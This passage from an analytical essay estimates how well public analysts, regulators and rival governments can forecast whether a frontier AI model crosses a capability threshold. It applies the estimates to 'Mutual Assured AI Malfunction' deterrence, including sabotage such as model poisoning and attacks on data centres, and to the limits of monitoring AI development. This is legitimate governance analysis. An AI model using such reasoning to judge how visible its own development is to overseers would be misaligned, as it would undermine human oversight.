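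The ranking of the inputs is less certain. If knowing the plan still left an error of 3.5 points, the plan would remove only 4 units of variance, a third of what the loss removes. If converting the loss into ability added an error of 3 points instead of 2, the loss would remove 7 units, less than the compute. The second possibility is a concern because the conversion figure comes from Ivanov's 19 open-weight models. Ivanov left out DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the larger open models, because it didn't fit on the available machine.

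The developer's advantage also depends on whether the trend holds. If it does, the public analyst's error may be only the 3 points that Epoch's interval implies, which would match the developer's accuracy in this example. The 6-point figure also allows for sudden changes of pace. Inside information is therefore probably worth little while the pace is steady and a great deal when it changes, but an outsider can't tell in advance whether it will change.

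### A threshold in one dangerous field

Suppose now that the threshold is for hacking and again lies four points above the public estimate, this time on a scale of hacking ability. The public variance is 64, of which 9 comes from compute, 4 from architecture and algorithms, 16 from data, 31 from post-training and testing, and 4 from measurement. If the plan and early results remove the same shares of the post-training error as before, the plan reduces that variance from 31 to 12, and early results reduce it to 8. Checkpoint scores on hacking tests reduce the variance from pretrained ability to 4.

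| Observer | Standard deviation | Chance of crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Public analyst | 8.0 | 31% |
| Analyst with the loss | 7.2 | 29% |
| Analyst with hacking checkpoint scores and post-training plan too | 4.5 | 19% |
| Developer | 4.0 | 16% |

The loss is much less useful here, removing at most 12 of the 64 units. A single fact about the data can matter more. Suppose outsiders think there is a 50% chance that Company X filtered out security material, and that a filter would lower hacking ability by 7 points. Learning whether the filter was used would shift the public analyst's estimate of that ability by 3.5 points, up if it wasn't and down if it was. The analyst's probability of a crossing would then move from 31% to 47% without the filter or 15% with it. For an observer who knows everything else the developer knows, those probabilities are 45% and 3%.

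General index scores can be misleading about a single field. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that Astra scored 166 on the general index, two points above Claude Fable 5.1, but 164 on the software index, three points below Fable 5.1. An analyst who used the general scores to compare the models' programming ability would have picked the wrong model and misjudged the gap between them by five points.

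The gap may be even larger for hacking. Astra scored four points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the general index. OpenAI reports that Sol scored 78.5% on ExploitBench. If the test's slope lies between those of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, Astra should have scored 83% to 89%. It scored 100%, although leaked answers may explain part of the difference.

The index can also mislead in the other direction. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores. A forecaster who converted a threshold such as "can replace the company's researchers" into an ECI score could therefore set that score much too low.

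### Errors to look for in someone else's forecast

A reader can check another person's forecast for several common mistakes:

- Counting compute and loss twice. A forecaster who subtracts 9 for compute and 12 for loss from a variance of 36 gets a standard deviation of 3.9. The correct figure in this budget is 4.8, because the two inputs mostly overlap. The same mistake can affect the central estimate. If a very large training run produced the low loss, the forecaster should not add points for both.
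- Treating errors as independent. Ten public analysts who each have an error of 6 points would have an average error of only 1.9 if their mistakes were unrelated. If the mistakes have a correlation of 0.8, because everyone reads the same sources, the figure is 5.4. In the Company X case this changes the chance of crossing from 2% to 23%.
- Ignoring hidden methods. If a secret method will add 3 points that no outsider expects, the public analyst should say 43%, not 25%. Readers should check whether the forecaster's past misses were mostly in one direction, and whether all the data come from before the latest change in training methods.
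- Trusting figures that a developer chose to release. Suppose a company runs three equally good tests, each with an error of 2 points, and publishes only the best result. That result will overstate the model's ability by 1.7 points on average. A company trying to stay below a regulatory threshold might publish the worst one instead.
- Assuming that extra steps improve a forecast. When Pimpale and colleagues predicted frontier scores directly from training compute, the typical error was 11.9 percentage points. Predicting Elo ratings from compute first, and then scores from the ratings, increased it to 19.7.

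### From a probability to a decision

A 25% chance of crossing may or may not justify action, depending on the costs. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, such as delaying a harmless model to add safeguards, and M the cost of missing a real crossing. If P is the probability of crossing, acting has an expected cost of (1 − P) × F, and waiting has an expected cost of P × M. Acting is cheaper when

P > F / (F + M)

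If missing a crossing is four times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. The public analyst, whose estimate is 25%, should recommend preparing the safeguards now. An analyst who learned that everything at Company X was as expected would recommend waiting, because the better-informed estimates of 11% and 9% are below the cutoff.

The rule can also be used to calculate the value of information. The figures below are averages over everything each observer might learn, measured in units where one false alarm is a loss of 1.

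| Observer | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Public analyst | 0.75 |
| Analyst with the loss | 0.50 |
| Analyst with checkpoint scores and post-training plan too | 0.29 |
| Developer | 0.26 |

A regulator with the loss, the checkpoint scores and the plan would avoid more than 90% of the cost that the developer could avoid with all its files. The regulator would have little reason to demand the architecture or the data mixture for a general threshold, but this would be different for a threshold in one field.

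### A government watching a rival's project

The same rule applies when the observer is a rival state, but both kinds of mistake are then much more serious. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists possible forms of sabotage, from cyberattacks and model poisoning to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. It adds that such a standoff is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it.

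In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states can see enough of each other's AI development for deterrence to work. A government might see a rival stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service and wrongly conclude that it is racing ahead. It might also miss a powerful new architecture. Arnold thinks Hendrycks and colleagues rely too heavily on chips, computing power and data centres, and points out that DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials because much of its progress came from better algorithms.

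The error budget supports this objection. The estimate of GPT-4.5's compute, based partly on satellite images, had an error equivalent to about 1.8 ECI points. If a government could estimate Company X's compute equally well, the variance of its forecast would fall from 36 to about 30, and the standard deviation from 6 to 5.5. The forecast chance of crossing would fall only from 25% to 23%. Even closer monitoring of the hardware could not lower the standard deviation below 5.2.

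MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that even developers can't reliably predict their next model's abilities, and that a foreign government must also predict them from a distance. MIRI also points to a circular argument in the proposal. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

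MIRI's other main objection is that sabotage may only delay a project. Developers watch training closely and can go back to an earlier checkpoint. Even the successful Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. If an action prevents a share q of the harm from a crossing, the cutoff becomes F / (F + q × M). The values of F and q below are invented, and M is set at 100.

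| Action | Cost of a false alarm | Share of harm prevented | Cutoff if fully effective | Cutoff with that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 2 | 20% | 2% | 9% |
| Open cyberattack | 20 | 40% | 17% | 33% |
| Missile strike on data centres | 100 | 70% | 50% | 59% |

A government that put the chance at 23% would carry out covert sabotage in either case, but it would launch an open cyberattack only if it believed the attack would fully work. Much therefore depends on whether MIRI is right about the limits of sabotage, as well as on how good the government's information is.

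The harm from a missed crossing, M, is even harder to estimate. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) expect that a state with sole access to superintelligence could dominate its rivals completely. They also note that Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether one country could gain a decisive lead when the US and China are probably only months apart. If Wildeford and Delaney are right, M is smaller and the cutoff is higher. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the proposal in more detail.

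If a government believes its survival is at stake, it might attack when the chance of crossing is as low as 1%. With a standard deviation of 5.5 points, the chance reaches 1% when the threshold is still about 13 points above the estimate, or eleven months away at 14 points a year. A government with the developer's files would wait until the threshold was 7 points away, or six months. A government without them would therefore attack about five months earlier. At a probability of 1%, 99 of every 100 such attacks would hit projects that were not about to cross the threshold.

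Arnold thinks China can track American progress more easily than the US can track Chinese progress, because security at American companies is lax and Chinese companies are harder to infiltrate, although Chinese open-weight models reveal a lot. If he is right and both governments face the same losses, the US would reach its cutoff earlier. China could also make its progress look slower than it is, which would lower American estimates. Once American officials suspected this, they would have to raise their estimates and widen the ranges around them, which could make an attack come sooner.

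Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, whether or not states adopt their proposal. They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. No state has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack, for example, although the US has never said exactly which attacks would lead to a nuclear response. Their main red line is a large fleet of AIs developing the next generation of AI without people. They expect such a fleet to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond in stages.

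They are right that visibility would be poor anyway, and full automation is easier to define than a doubling in the pace of research. But automation may not be much easier to detect from another country, since even METR, after eleven weeks inside Anthropic, could rule out neither a 1.3-fold nor a 3-fold speedup. The data centre inspections that Hendrycks and Khoja recommend would mainly reveal compute. Sharing checkpoint scores and post-training plans as well would reveal more, but a state that did so could lose its lead.

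MIRI suggests moving the red line back to something easier to observe, such as advanced chip production or large concentrations of computing power. A government could assess those far more accurately than it could assess a model's abilities. But many data centres that crossed such a line would never have produced a dangerous model, so states would have to accept many false alarms and give up some of the benefits of advanced AI.
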